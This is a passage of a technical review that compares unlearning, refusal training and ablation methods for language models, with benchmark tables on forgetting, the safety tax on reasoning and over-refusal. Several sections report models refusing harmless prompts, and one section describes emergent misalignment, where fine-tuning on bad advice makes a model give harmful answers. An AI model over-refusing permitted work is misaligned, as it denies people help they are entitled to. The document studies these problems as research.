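The way RASLIK chooses the retain set may also leave some knowledge unprotected from forgetting. A negative g_f·g_r means that forgetting and retention push the weights in compatible directions, which makes training easier. But the knowledge most at risk has a positive g_f·g_r, and RASLIK does not select it for the retain set. Liu and colleagues measured retention with questions unrelated to the target, so they did not test whether closely related facts survived.

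### Training on the boundary

*RULE* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) treats unlearning as learning which questions to refuse. It first fine-tunes the model to refuse a sample of questions about the target, such as Stephen King. This makes the model refuse similar questions about other people as well, so *RULE* adds boundary questions, which are as close as possible to the forget set without belonging to it. It creates them by replacing the target's name with another, such as J.K. Rowling. Reinforcement learning on both kinds of question then teaches the model where to stop refusing.

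On a question about the target, the model receives half the reward for refusing and half for naming the person concerned. On a boundary question, it receives half for not refusing and half for giving an answer close enough to the original model's. The method requires only 12% of the forget data, plus boundary data 8% the size of the usual retain set.

The next table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on RWKU, a benchmark about real people. The scores measure overlap with the correct answers, and the retain questions cover facts close to the target. SimNPO is a version of NPO that does not use the original model as a reference.

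| Method | Forget score (lower is better) | Retain score | Retain points lost per point forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9 | 87.6 | – |
| Gradient difference | 68.8 | 81.4 | 0.77 |
| NPO | 40.3 | 75.1 | 0.34 |
| SimNPO | 40.1 | 76.5 | 0.30 |
| Refusal fine-tuning only | 57.1 | 77.4 | 0.52 |
| RULE | 27.7 | 73.7 | 0.28 |
| RULE without boundary questions | 19.9 | 23.6 | 1.12 |

RULE forgot more than NPO and SimNPO but retained slightly less, so it extended the frontier without dominating either of them. When the researchers replaced the boundary questions with questions from another person's forget set (last row), the model lost more of the neighbouring knowledge than of the target knowledge. Using the boundary questions instead raised retention by 50 points and reduced forgetting by only about 8.

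Like JensUn++, RULE trains the model to refuse, so it is best judged as a method for controlling access to knowledge. Controlling access may be enough for a hosted chatbot, but a developer who releases the weights needs stronger evidence.

### Facts that reveal other facts

A forget set can also be too narrow. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (Khan, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about a company's plan to buy another for $850 million. Removing that sentence may not be enough if another training example says that the company's largest investment this year is worth about $850 million.

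Their method, GraphSU, looks for such examples before unlearning begins. It links training examples that share people or organisations, relationships or answer values, that have similar meanings, or whose gradients point in similar directions. It then spreads a score through these links from the listed facts:

s_new = (1 − ρ)Pᵀs_old + ρs₀

Here s₀ is the starting score, divided equally among the listed facts, P contains the link strengths, and ρ sets how much of the score returns to the listed facts each round. Examples with many strong, short connections to those facts score highest. During training, the listed facts have a forget weight of 1, and up to 72 of the highest-scoring neighbours have a weight of at most 0.35.

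Khan and colleagues tested GraphSU on *TOFU* and compared it with the same training objective applied only to the listed facts. They measured leakage, the percentage of recovery questions, such as paraphrases and fill-in-the-blank sentences, to which the model gave an answer very close to the removed one.

| Model | What the model should forget | Leakage, listed facts only | Leakage, GraphSU | Retain perplexity, listed facts only | Retain perplexity, GraphSU |
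|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | Whole answers | 93.3 | 46.8 | 2.61 | 3.27 |
| GPT-2 Medium | A person's profile | 96.3 | 54.6 | 4.40 | 4.94 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Part of an answer | 100.0 | 81.7 | 7.90 | 1.91 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Whole answers | 93.7 | 13.3 | 1.05 | 1.96 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | A person's profile | 25.1 | 15.5 | 1.04 | 1.35 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Part of an answer | 94.3 | 87.0 | 1.56 | 1.07 |

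For whole answers and profiles, GraphSU reduced leakage but raised perplexity, so this table alone cannot show whether it improved the trade-off or was just a stronger intervention. Other GPT-2 results support a real improvement. When the model had to forget whole answers, its token F1 on retained questions was 42.4% with GraphSU and 39.1% without it, so GraphSU did better on both forgetting and retention. Both scores are still poor compared with the 72.6% the model scored before unlearning, and a perplexity of 3.27 does not reveal a 30-point loss.

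The size of the benefit also depends on the recovery questions. On new questions written by a separate language model that had not seen the original templates, GraphSU's advantage for whole answers on GPT-2 was 12.5 points, compared with 46 on the original questions. The new test also used a different leakage detector, which may account for some of the difference. All the results come from one training run per condition.

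### When forget and retain knowledge overlap

RULE protects knowledge close to the target, while GraphSU weakens it. Both approaches can be right, because some neighbouring facts only resemble the target and others reveal it. Facts about J.K. Rowling do not reveal anything about Stephen King, so a model can keep one set and lose the other. But the value of a company's largest investment may reveal the price of a secret purchase, in which case a model that keeps the first fact has not fully lost the second.

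Unlearning often damages knowledge that resembles the target because the training data do not distinguish the two. *The WMDP Benchmark* tested CUT, an early version of RMU that pushed activations towards those of a "novice" instead of in a random direction. CUT reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to guessing, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Knowledge of college biology held up, but knowledge of introductory virology and computer security fell sharply. The retain set consisted of general Wikipedia text, so training did little to preserve either of those two subjects.

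A retain set from the same field is the obvious remedy, but CUT worked better with unrelated text than with the sets built for biology and cybersecurity, because closely related text tended to reteach the model what it was supposed to forget. RULE's boundary questions avoid much of this problem by keeping the form of the question but changing the person it asks about. Peleg and colleagues' results with SUITE also suggest that better data could prevent much of the damage.

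A more selective objective may also help. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU and similar methods for disturbing activations without regard to which features matter, a problem when the knowledge to be forgotten and the knowledge to be retained occupy overlapping parts of the activation space. It proposes disturbing only selected features.

Some of the capability loss will probably remain whichever algorithm developers use. GraphSU did worst when it had to remove one part of an answer and keep the rest, with leakage still above 80% on both models. If the retained facts logically imply the forgotten one, a model that can still reason may be able to infer it. The developer then has to decide which of those facts to remove as well, and should count their loss as part of the target effect only if that decision came before the results.

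## Refusal training

Refusal training can make a model worse at tasks it still attempts, or make it refuse harmless ones. Papers often call either loss a "tax", an idea that goes back to the "alignment tax" of 2021 and 2022. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) credit Askell and colleagues (2021) with the first study of the alignment tax, which raised the possibility that aligned models are weaker than unaligned ones.

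*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. This definition merges the two costs, because most benchmarks mark a refusal as wrong. If a model refuses a share r of the questions and correctly answers a share a of the rest, its score is

(1 − r)a

Suppose a model correctly answers 60% of the questions it attempts, however many it refuses. If its refusals rise from 10% to 36% of questions, its score falls from 54% to 38%, even though it is as able as before.

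### How a model learns to refuse

In supervised training, developers pair requests with the responses they want, which are refusals when the request is harmful, and train the model to make those responses more probable. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, so their training examples include it too. Preference training, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), takes two responses to the same request and makes the better one more likely relative to the other. Reinforcement learning scores responses that the model writes itself.

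The strength of refusal training depends on the number of training steps, the share of refusals, and the weight that the reward gives to safety relative to helpfulness. The amount of data alone is a poor guide to strength. Xie and colleagues trained a small reasoning model, s1.1-7B, on three safety datasets, using either ten examples or the whole set. The table gives the average share of safe responses on three tests of harmful requests and jailbreaks, and the share of prompts the model did not refuse on XSTest, a benchmark of harmless prompts with alarming wording.

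| Dataset | Examples | Safe responses (%) | Harmless prompts not refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 38.3 | 100.0 |
| DirectRefusal | 10 | 89.3 | 51.8 |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 99.5 | 49.8 |
| STAR-1 | 10 | 98.2 | 30.2 |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 98.4 | 49.2 |
| R1-ACT | 10 | 88.4 | 43.8 |
| R1-ACT | 959 | 98.4 | 81.2 |

Ten examples produced most of the target effect but made the model refuse between 48% and 70% of the harmless prompts. With R1-ACT, training on the full dataset produced more of the target effect and fewer of these refusals. The ten examples were all harmful requests, whereas the full set includes 100 harmless ones, with reasoning that starts with an assessment of whether the request is harmful. The harmless examples probably taught the model when not to refuse, much as RULE's boundary questions did in unlearning.

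### The safety tax on reasoning models

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured what refusal training does to a model that has already learnt to reason. They copied the order of training from DeepSeek-R1, whose developers trained it for reasoning first and safety second. Starting with three finished reasoning models of 32 billion parameters, they ran five passes of supervised training on one of two datasets, each with 1,000 examples:

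- DirectRefusal pairs every harmful request with the same line of working, "I should not answer this question!", and a refusal.
- SafeChain has long, varied working, which another reasoning model generated, before each answer.

They then asked 1,000 new harmful questions and used a classifier to count the harmful answers. These are the results for s1.1-32B, in percent:

| Stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
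|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Reasoning training had made the model much more likely to give harmful answers. DirectRefusal almost eliminated them, but accuracy fell below its level before reasoning training. SafeChain removed about half of the harmful answers and reduced average accuracy by 7 points. DirectRefusal therefore removed more harmful answers, but it lost 0.52 points of accuracy per point of harmfulness removed, compared with 0.24 for SafeChain. AIME has only 30 problems, so the drop from 40.0% to 13.3% means eight fewer correct answers, but accuracy also fell on the two larger tests.

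The other two models were tested for accuracy only on GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered accuracy by about 15 points in both and cut harmful answers from 50.7% to 6.3% in one and from 29.5% to 1.2% in the other. SafeChain gave less consistent results. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, it reduced accuracy by 1 point and harmful answers by 8.6 points. In LIMO-32B, accuracy fell by 8 points and harmful answers rose by 1 point, so the model did better on both measures without SafeChain.

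Huang and colleagues tested each dataset at only one strength, so it is unclear whether fewer than five passes of DirectRefusal would have given a better trade-off. Xie and colleagues later trained s1.1-7B on varying amounts of DirectRefusal data, and its reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% with 100 examples to 16.4% with 600. Much of this loss was probably avoidable, since ten examples had already made 89% of responses safe.

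### Keeping the training text close to the model's own

The reasoning in SafeChain's examples came from a larger DeepSeek model, and the DeepSeek model in the experiment lost the least accuracy. Huang and colleagues suggested that safety examples do less damage when they resemble the model's own writing. But the smaller DeepSeek model also became only slightly safer, so its small loss in accuracy may be due to a weak intervention.

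Xie and colleagues tested the idea directly with distribution-grounded refinement (DGR). The model to be trained first rewrites the reasoning and answer of each safety example in its own words. If a rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens or comments on the rewriting task, a filter restores the original text. Supervised training then proceeds as usual. The next table compares original and rewritten data for s1.1-7B. Accuracy is the average over GPQA, MATH500, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, and harmful answers are counted on a separate set of 1,000 questions.

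| Dataset | Version | Accuracy (%) | Safe responses (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.8 | 38.3 | 55.1 |
| DirectRefusal | Original | 18.5 | 99.5 | 1.2 |
| DirectRefusal | Rewritten | 48.7 | 96.3 | 1.9 |
| STAR-1 | Original | 40.7 | 98.4 | 17.1 |
| STAR-1 | Rewritten | 44.1 | 98.1 | 4.8 |
| R1-ACT | Original | 21.1 | 98.4 | 40.0 |
| R1-ACT | Rewritten | 42.3 | 98.4 | 39.9 |

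The clearest evidence comes from R1-ACT, where rewriting doubled accuracy without reducing safety on either measure. With DirectRefusal, rewriting restored 30 points of accuracy but made the model slightly less safe, mostly on jailbreaks, where safe responses fell from 98.8% to 91.2%. The pattern was the same for the larger s1.1-32B, where rewriting raised accuracy after training from 47.0% to 60.1%, compared with 68.4% before training, but reduced safe responses to jailbreaks from 91.6% to 82.0%.

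Xie and colleagues got the best balance of safety and accuracy from a gentler kind of training, a memory-saving version of LoRA. With rewritten DirectRefusal data, it gave 98.7% safe responses and an accuracy of 59.2%, which is slightly above the untrained model's. Training the same way on the original data had no effect on safety, and the model scored the same as the untrained model on all three tests. Because the difference between the two datasets is so large, the result is worth repeating before anyone relies on it.

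The reason rewriting helps is less certain. Xie and colleagues found that models whose answers to mathematics problems stayed closer to the original model's also stayed more accurate. That correlation is partly circular, since a model that gets a problem wrong will usually write something different from the original model's answer. Rewriting also replaces one fixed worked solution with many variants, so variety may matter as much as familiarity. The results are also noisy. Accuracy was 16.4% in one experiment and 29.0% in another for what appears to be the same condition, training on 600 original examples.

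Other work also suggests that the size of the tax depends on the method. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) observes that reasoning models are much safer when they answer without writing out their reasoning. It trains them to make the safety decision before that reasoning begins, and reports reasoning performance comparable to the original models'. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) uses a short supervised stage, then reinforcement learning on moderately difficult requests with rewards that software can check. It aims to improve safety without compromising general capability. Huang et al. and Xie et al. used only supervised training, so their figures may not apply to reinforcement learning.

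### When refusals rise and the answers stay as good

Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) reached an apparently opposite result in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*. They asked 26 models how people in 16 Middle Eastern and North African countries would answer 864 questions from opinion surveys. Accuracy was 1 minus the distance between the model's answer and the survey average, with that distance measured as a fraction of the answer scale's width. Twenty-nine of the questions covered subjects that safety training often targets, such as homosexuality and domestic violence.

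The clearest evidence comes from successive versions of OLMo-3 32B, whose developers publish the model after each stage of training:

| Training stage | Refusals of sensitive questions (%) | Accuracy on those it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 9.3 | 0.599 |
| DPO | 18.6 | 0.670 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.7 | 0.667 |

Refusals nearly quadrupled, yet accuracy did not fall. This could be misleading if the model had started refusing the questions it would have answered worst. To check, Zahraei and colleagues used the logits at the moment of refusal to estimate what each model would have answered. Across the models, these withheld answers were slightly more accurate than the answers given (0.718 compared with 0.690). The average advantage disappeared on a wider set of 222 sensitive questions, so it may apply only to the subjects that safety training targets most. They also found that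 changing the strength of a refusal direction in the activations moved the refusal rate from 0% to 100%, and that removing the direction made the model give answers it had withheld.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Zahraei and colleagues use "safety tax" to mean how much more often models refuse sensitive questions than harmless ones, a gap that averaged 11.5 points in instruction-tuned models. Huang and colleagues use it to mean lost accuracy on reasoning tests, where a refusal counts as an error. Zahraei and colleagues' task, choosing a number on a survey scale, takes little reasoning, so it would not show whether a model had stopped working through hard problems. OLMo's developers also trained it on a broad mixture of tasks, whereas Huang and colleagues' final training stage contained only safety examples.

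Training on the original DirectRefusal data lowered s1.1-7B's score on MATH500 from 81.4% to 10.2%. Most of this loss probably came from wrong or poorly reasoned answers rather than refusals. By the formula above, refusals alone would explain the loss only if the model had refused 87% of the problems, yet it refused only about half of the XSTest prompts, which resemble harmful requests far more than algebra does. Smaller losses are harder to interpret. Training on SafeChain lowered s1.1-32B's MATH500 score from 91.6% to 87.4%, a drop that could be explained by the model refusing fewer than 5% of the problems. Neither study of reasoning models counts refusals separately on these tests.

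*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, similarly concludes that studies in the wider literature on the alignment tax measure different things. Together, these studies justify measuring safety and usefulness jointly, without assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

### Harmful compliance and over-refusal on one graph

For over-refusal, the natural graph plots the share of harmless requests a model refuses against the share of harmful requests it answers unsafely. Lower is better on both axes. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, plotted 21 openly available models this way on OR-Bench, a benchmark that includes harmless prompts resembling unsafe ones. Five of the models show how widely the results vary:

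| Model | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Harmful prompts answered unsafely (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26 | 29.71 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70 | 11.70 |

None of these five models matches or beats Qwen, Falcon or DeepSeek on both measures. Qwen is the best choice for almost any developer, since DeepSeek's refusal rate on harmless prompts is only half a percentage point lower and it answers nearly 30% of harmful prompts unsafely. Airavata refuses many harmless prompts and still answers many harmful ones unsafely, so frequent refusals do not guarantee safety.

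Across all 21 models, the two rates had a correlation of −0.03, but strengthening refusal training could still involve a trade-off within each model. The models come from different companies with different methods, so the graph compares the quality of their training as well as its strength. The rise in OLMo's refusals from one training stage to the next is closer to a test of whether the trade-off exists within a single model.

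Refusal rates also vary widely by subject. On a dataset of statements about social groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud of their Jewish heritage. Two language-model judges agreed closely on which responses were refusals but much less on which were harmful, so the measurements of harm are less certain than those of refusal.

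Professional requests make it harder to decide which refusals are correct. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) contains 47 sets of three protein-design tasks that differ only in the protein involved: an ordinary human protein (benign), one from a dangerous pathogen (borderline) or one from a tightly controlled pathogen or toxin (dual-use). It scores 19 models by Youden's J, the refusal rate on dual-use tasks minus the rate on benign ones. But the dual-use tasks describe legitimate research, such as designing a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, so a good assistant might reasonably help with them. Another 15 prompts explicitly ask for help making something more harmful. Applied Scientific Intelligence, the company behind the benchmark, publishes a leaderboard whose J values match the refusal rate on those 15 prompts minus the benign rate. The table shows both versions of the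 score for four models, with refusal rates in percent.

| Model | Benign | Dual-use | Clearly harmful | J, dual-use | J, clearly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 82 | 100 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33 | 100 | 100 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 17 | 96 | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0 | 7 | 89 | 0.07 | 0.89 |

Gemini and Nemotron look almost indiscriminate on the first score and excellent on the second. A trade-off frontier for refusal is meaningful only once a developer has decided which requests the model should refuse.

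Some of these refusals may not come from refusal training. Nearly all of the Claude models' refusals had the same recorded reason, and every refusal of a clearly harmful prompt came from a content filter in the company's service. Weidener and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the models were accessed, not to their weights. Testing the model without such filters, and then testing the complete service separately, would help separate the effect of training from that of the filters.

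### Rewarding safe partial answers

Refusal training usually treats each request as one to answer fully or decline. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show how this can fail. OpenAI's o3 model received two requests for the same details of how to ignite a pyrotechnic compound. It answered the one phrased as an engineering calculation and refused the one that began "Tell me how". Their alternative, safe-completion training, judges the response instead of the user's apparent intent. The model first learns from examples of direct answers, partial answers that leave out dangerous detail, and refusals that suggest alternatives. Reinforcement learning then gives each response the reward

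reward = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. In an invented case, a full answer has h = 1 and s = 0.2, a general overview has 0.6 and 1, and a bare refusal has 0.1 and 1. The rewards are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, so training favours the overview. A reward for correct refusal alone would favour the last response.

OpenAI compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, safe completions improved safety on dual-use requests and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones. Among responses graded as safe, helpfulness rose slightly for benign and dual-use requests and by more than a point on a four-point scale for malicious ones. The gain on malicious requests is partly because a bare refusal gets the lowest mark on the scale.

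In a more independent check, human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, judged 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. The new training therefore seems to have improved the trade-off between safety and helpfulness for these requests. The experiment does not measure whether the model lost ability in subjects such as mathematics.

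OpenAI adopted safe completions for GPT-5. Zahraei and colleagues found that GPT-5 had almost no extra refusals on sensitive survey questions and answered them more accurately than any other model they tested. These findings fit OpenAI's results, although GPT-5 also differs from those models in many ways besides safe completions.

### Paired rates in system cards

Developers publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. Anthropic's cards report both how often a model responds harmlessly to harmful requests and how often it refuses benign ones. Anthropic says its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 added harder versions of both tests. According to *Section 8*, an online digest of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model gave harmless responses to 97.84% of harmful requests and refused 0.06% of benign ones, compared with 99.27% and 0.71% for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6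 therefore did better on harmful requests, and Mythos Preview did better on benign ones. The difference on harmful requests came almost entirely from questions about illegal and controlled substances.

The trade-off between these two operating points depends on how common harmful requests are. If 1,000 of 100,000 requests were harmful and the test rates applied, Mythos Preview would give about 14 more harmful responses than Opus 4.6 and about 640 fewer needless refusals. Rates in actual use will differ because the test prompts are not a random sample of user requests.

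Later models moved in different directions:

- In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.
- In July, Anthropic reported high rates of harmless responses for Claude Opus 5, with over-refusal among the lowest of any recent model.
- In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described a model that rarely over-refused but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models.

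Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has stricter filters for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic acknowledges that these filters block some benign uses. The over-refusal rate of the model alone would not include those blocked uses.

OpenAI's main measure covers harmful responses but not over-refusal. The GPT-5.6 system card reports the share of responses that do not break OpenAI's policy, using prompts chosen because earlier models handled them badly. A model that refused everything would score 100%, so this figure needs a matching over-refusal rate. The scores can also overstate harm. OpenAI traced a low score for GPT-5.5 on hateful content to requests to translate offensive text, which its policy allows.

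With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI made the strength of refusal adjustable after training. The model can refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. Its refusal rates on harmful and benign requests therefore need to be measured separately for flagged and ordinary users.

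## Ablating circuits, features and weights

Ablation is more selective than refusal training, which changes whichever weights lower the loss. Researchers first find the parts of the model that produce an unwanted behaviour, then remove only those parts. The parts can be connections in a circuit, attention heads, neurons, features or single weights. Removing more of them makes the intervention stronger.

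### Finding the parts

The standard way to find out what a component contributes is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on an input x, replaces the component's activation a with its activation a′ from a different input, and records the change in some measure M of the output, such as the probability of an answer:

importance = M(x, with a replaced by a′) − M(x)

*A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (Cheng, Chen et al., 2026) gives the example of two sentences that differ only in using "is" or "are". Patching between them shows which components handle singular and plural verbs.

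Patching needs a separate run for every component, which is far too slow for billions of weights. Attribution scores estimate the same effects from gradients. For a weight W and a loss L on the unwanted behaviour, the score is

|W · ∂L/∂W|

which approximates how much the loss would change if W were zero. A similar formula scores connections. It multiplies the change in the sending component's activation by the gradient at the receiving one. These estimates treat the effect as a straight line, so they can miss parts whose influence levels off. Averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs reduces this error.

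### Zero, mean or resampled values

Researchers can replace a component's output with zeros, with its average output, or with its output on an unrelated text (resampling). The choice can change the result, as Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found. Before calculating the logits, a model divides the final activation vector by a factor S that is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a component usually shortens the vector, so S falls to S′ and every other contribution grows. If D is the component's direct effect, meaning what its own output adds to the logit of the correct token, then

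Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔD

Suppose the logit is 15, the component's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the component changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the 0.51 decrease.

Rushing and Nanda examined one attention head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it mattered most. S/S′ exceeded 1 on all of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with zeros, on 99% with averages and on 91% with resampled values. Zeroing another head sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been helping. Averages and resampled values are therefore better for judging what a component does. But pruning methods such as Selective Pruning and Forget-Retain Pruning delete components permanently, so anyone planning a deletion should test with zeros too.

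### Why deeper cuts do more damage

Few components serve only the unwanted behaviour. *CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the circuit that Zephyr-7B uses for questions about cyberattacks with the one it uses to classify the sentiment of a text. Only 3.7% of the components could be removed without harming sentiment classification. Another 44.2% were in conflict, because removing them would harm that task and keeping them would preserve the hazardous knowledge. The paper calls these components neurons, but they include whole matrices within attention heads. A developer who keeps removing components soon has to remove shared ones.

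Other components can also compensate for a missing one. Researchers noticed this in 2022 and 2023, while using ablation mainly to understand how models work. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed single attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed factual sentences. In their examples, when they removed layer 18, layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Some later layers that normally lower the leading answer's logit also lowered it less. The developers had trained this model without dropout, which switches off parts at random during training, so that kind of training cannot explain the compensation.

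*Copy Suppression* (2023) traced such compensation to particular heads. After three heads that copy a name into the output were removed, two heads that normally suppress copying accounted for 39% of the recovery.

Rushing and Nanda measured this recovery, or self-repair, for single heads across several families of models:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔD

If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the remaining 0.3 is self-repair. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. The change of scale described above may explain about 30% of the self-repair.

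Ranking a model's parts by the effect of removing each one alone can miss important parts when others compensate for the loss. If either of two attention heads can supply a dangerous fact, removing just one changes nothing, so both look unimportant even though removing both would eliminate the fact. A developer following the ranking may remove many less relevant parts before reaching that pair, damaging the model's other abilities. Copying activations from a run that produces the fact into a harmless run can help identify such heads, because either head's activation may be enough to produce the fact. Testing the removal of whole groups can also help, since the effects of single removals do not simply add up.

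### Switching features off during fine-tuning

If a model can work around a missing part, the timing of the ablation may matter. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) removes a concept from the activations while the model is learning from new data. Let the columns of Q be perpendicular directions of length 1 that represent the concept. At the chosen layers, each activation h becomes

h′ = h − QQᵀh

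Training cannot then lower the loss by using those directions, so the model has to learn the data in some other way.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, set features from a sparse autoencoder to zero to try to stop a model from writing insecure code. The model had been trained on examples of such code labelled with warnings not to use it, which raised the share of insecure outputs from 16.7% to 76.7%. In the ablation tests, setting four features to zero while the model wrote left the rate at 88%. Fine-tuning with the identified features set to zero brought it to 0%.

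Enkhbayar attributes the difference to redundant circuits that compensate during use. The four features may also have been only a small part of what the model relied on, and the paper reports no control with randomly chosen features. The four features came from Gemma-2-2B, whereas the main behavioural tests used Llama-3.2-3B, and features do not carry over from one model to another. Enkhbayar describes the loss on HumanEval, a programming test, as modest but gives no figure, so readers cannot place this result on a trade-off frontier.

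*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) provides a better-controlled comparison. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad advice in one field can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Before this fine-tuning, Nadaf had the model read identical responses after a description of the speaker as either reckless or careful, then used the differences in activations to define a small set of directions to remove.

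| Directions removed | When | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.7% |
| Reckless-speaker directions | During fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Random directions | During fine-tuning | 27.5% |
| Reckless-speaker directions | During use only | About 36% fewer |

Ablation during use had a larger effect here than in Enkhbayar's experiment, though the 95% interval for the reduction was wide, from 17% to 52%. The random control used the same number of directions but was not matched for how much of the activations they accounted for, so it is a weaker control than it appears.

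The ablation also eliminated the behaviour that the fine-tuning was supposed to teach, reducing adherence to the narrow task from 0.902 to 0. That task was giving bad advice, so the loss does not matter in this case, and the adherence score partly measures the same thing as the harmful answers. But a developer who wants to keep a useful skill learned from imperfect training data would need to show that the skill survives the ablation.

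Editing the finished weights was less successful. Nadaf cleared the directions from the matrices that write to the activations, then added the reckless-speaker vector to see how easily the behaviour returned. It returned at the same strength as in the unedited model. About 97% of the direction measured after the edit lay within the space the edit was meant to clear. All of Nadaf's edits of this kind used the same method of translating activation directions into weights, so a different method might work better.

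### Sorting the parts before changing them

CLUE finds one circuit for the forget set and one for the retain set. It tries to improve the trade-off between forgetting and retained capability by treating components exclusive to one circuit differently from those shared by both. It first works out whether each component needs all of its inputs (an AND gate) or any one of them (an OR gate). A logic solver then looks for a set of components whose removal would break the forget circuit and leave the retain circuit working.

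Suppose the retain circuit needs both B and C. If the forget circuit needs both A and B, removing A disables it without affecting the retain circuit. If the forget circuit can work with either A or B, both must be removed to disable it, but removing B also breaks the retain circuit. A is then a forget component and B is a conflict component.

CLUE fine-tunes both kinds of component rather than deleting them. It trains the forget components with the forget loss alone for one pass through the data, then the conflict components with both losses for five passes. The next table shows accuracy in percent when Zephyr-7B had to forget cyberattack knowledge and keep its ability to judge sentiment. WAGLE is an earlier localization method that scores individual weights.

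| Method | Weights changed | Cyberattack questions | Sentiment | Seven other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.5 | 72.7 | 62.4 |
| Fine-tuning without localization | 100 | 32.8 | 63.2 | 35.2 |
| WAGLE | 90 | 29.2 | 77.1 | 38.4 |
| CLUE | 58 | 26.7 | 91.0 | 38.8 |

CLUE beats the other methods on every score, but its advantage is mostly on the task in the retain set. Average accuracy on the other benchmarks fell by almost 24 points, to little more than the one-third or so expected from guessing. CLUE therefore offers a better trade-off than the other methods, but still a poor one that few developers would accept.

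The retain set is probably part of the problem, since it covered one narrow task. When Chen and colleagues added more tasks to it, general ability improved but forgetting weakened, because more components were in conflict. They also tested the sorting by training all the weights in the second stage, instead of only the conflict components, which lowered sentiment accuracy by 26.4 points and barely changed forgetting. They also tried skipping the first stage, which made forgetting 4.5 points worse and lowered sentiment accuracy by less than a point.

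### How much of the model has to change

LOCUS, which Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, introduced, makes narrower changes in three stages:

1. Locate. Das and Roy pair each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic and patch activations in both directions. They keep the top 20% of components at each level, from layers down to single matrices, and use attribution scores to choose which weights in those matrices training may change.
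2. Project. They find the main directions in which activations differ between the paired questions, take out the parts that overlap with ordinary use, and remove the remaining directions Q from each matrix: W′ = W(I − λQQᵀ), where I is the identity matrix and λ is between 0 and 1.
3. Harden. They train the chosen weights to forget for 100 steps, after removing from the gradient the directions that affect retained abilities most.

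These are the results for Qwen3-8B. The hazardous score is average accuracy on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry questions, and perplexity is on Wikipedia text.

| Method | Hazardous score (%) | MMLU (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1 | 67.4 | 8.42 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.8 | 56.8 | 14.85 |
| Gradient difference | 41.3 | 60.2 | 11.20 |
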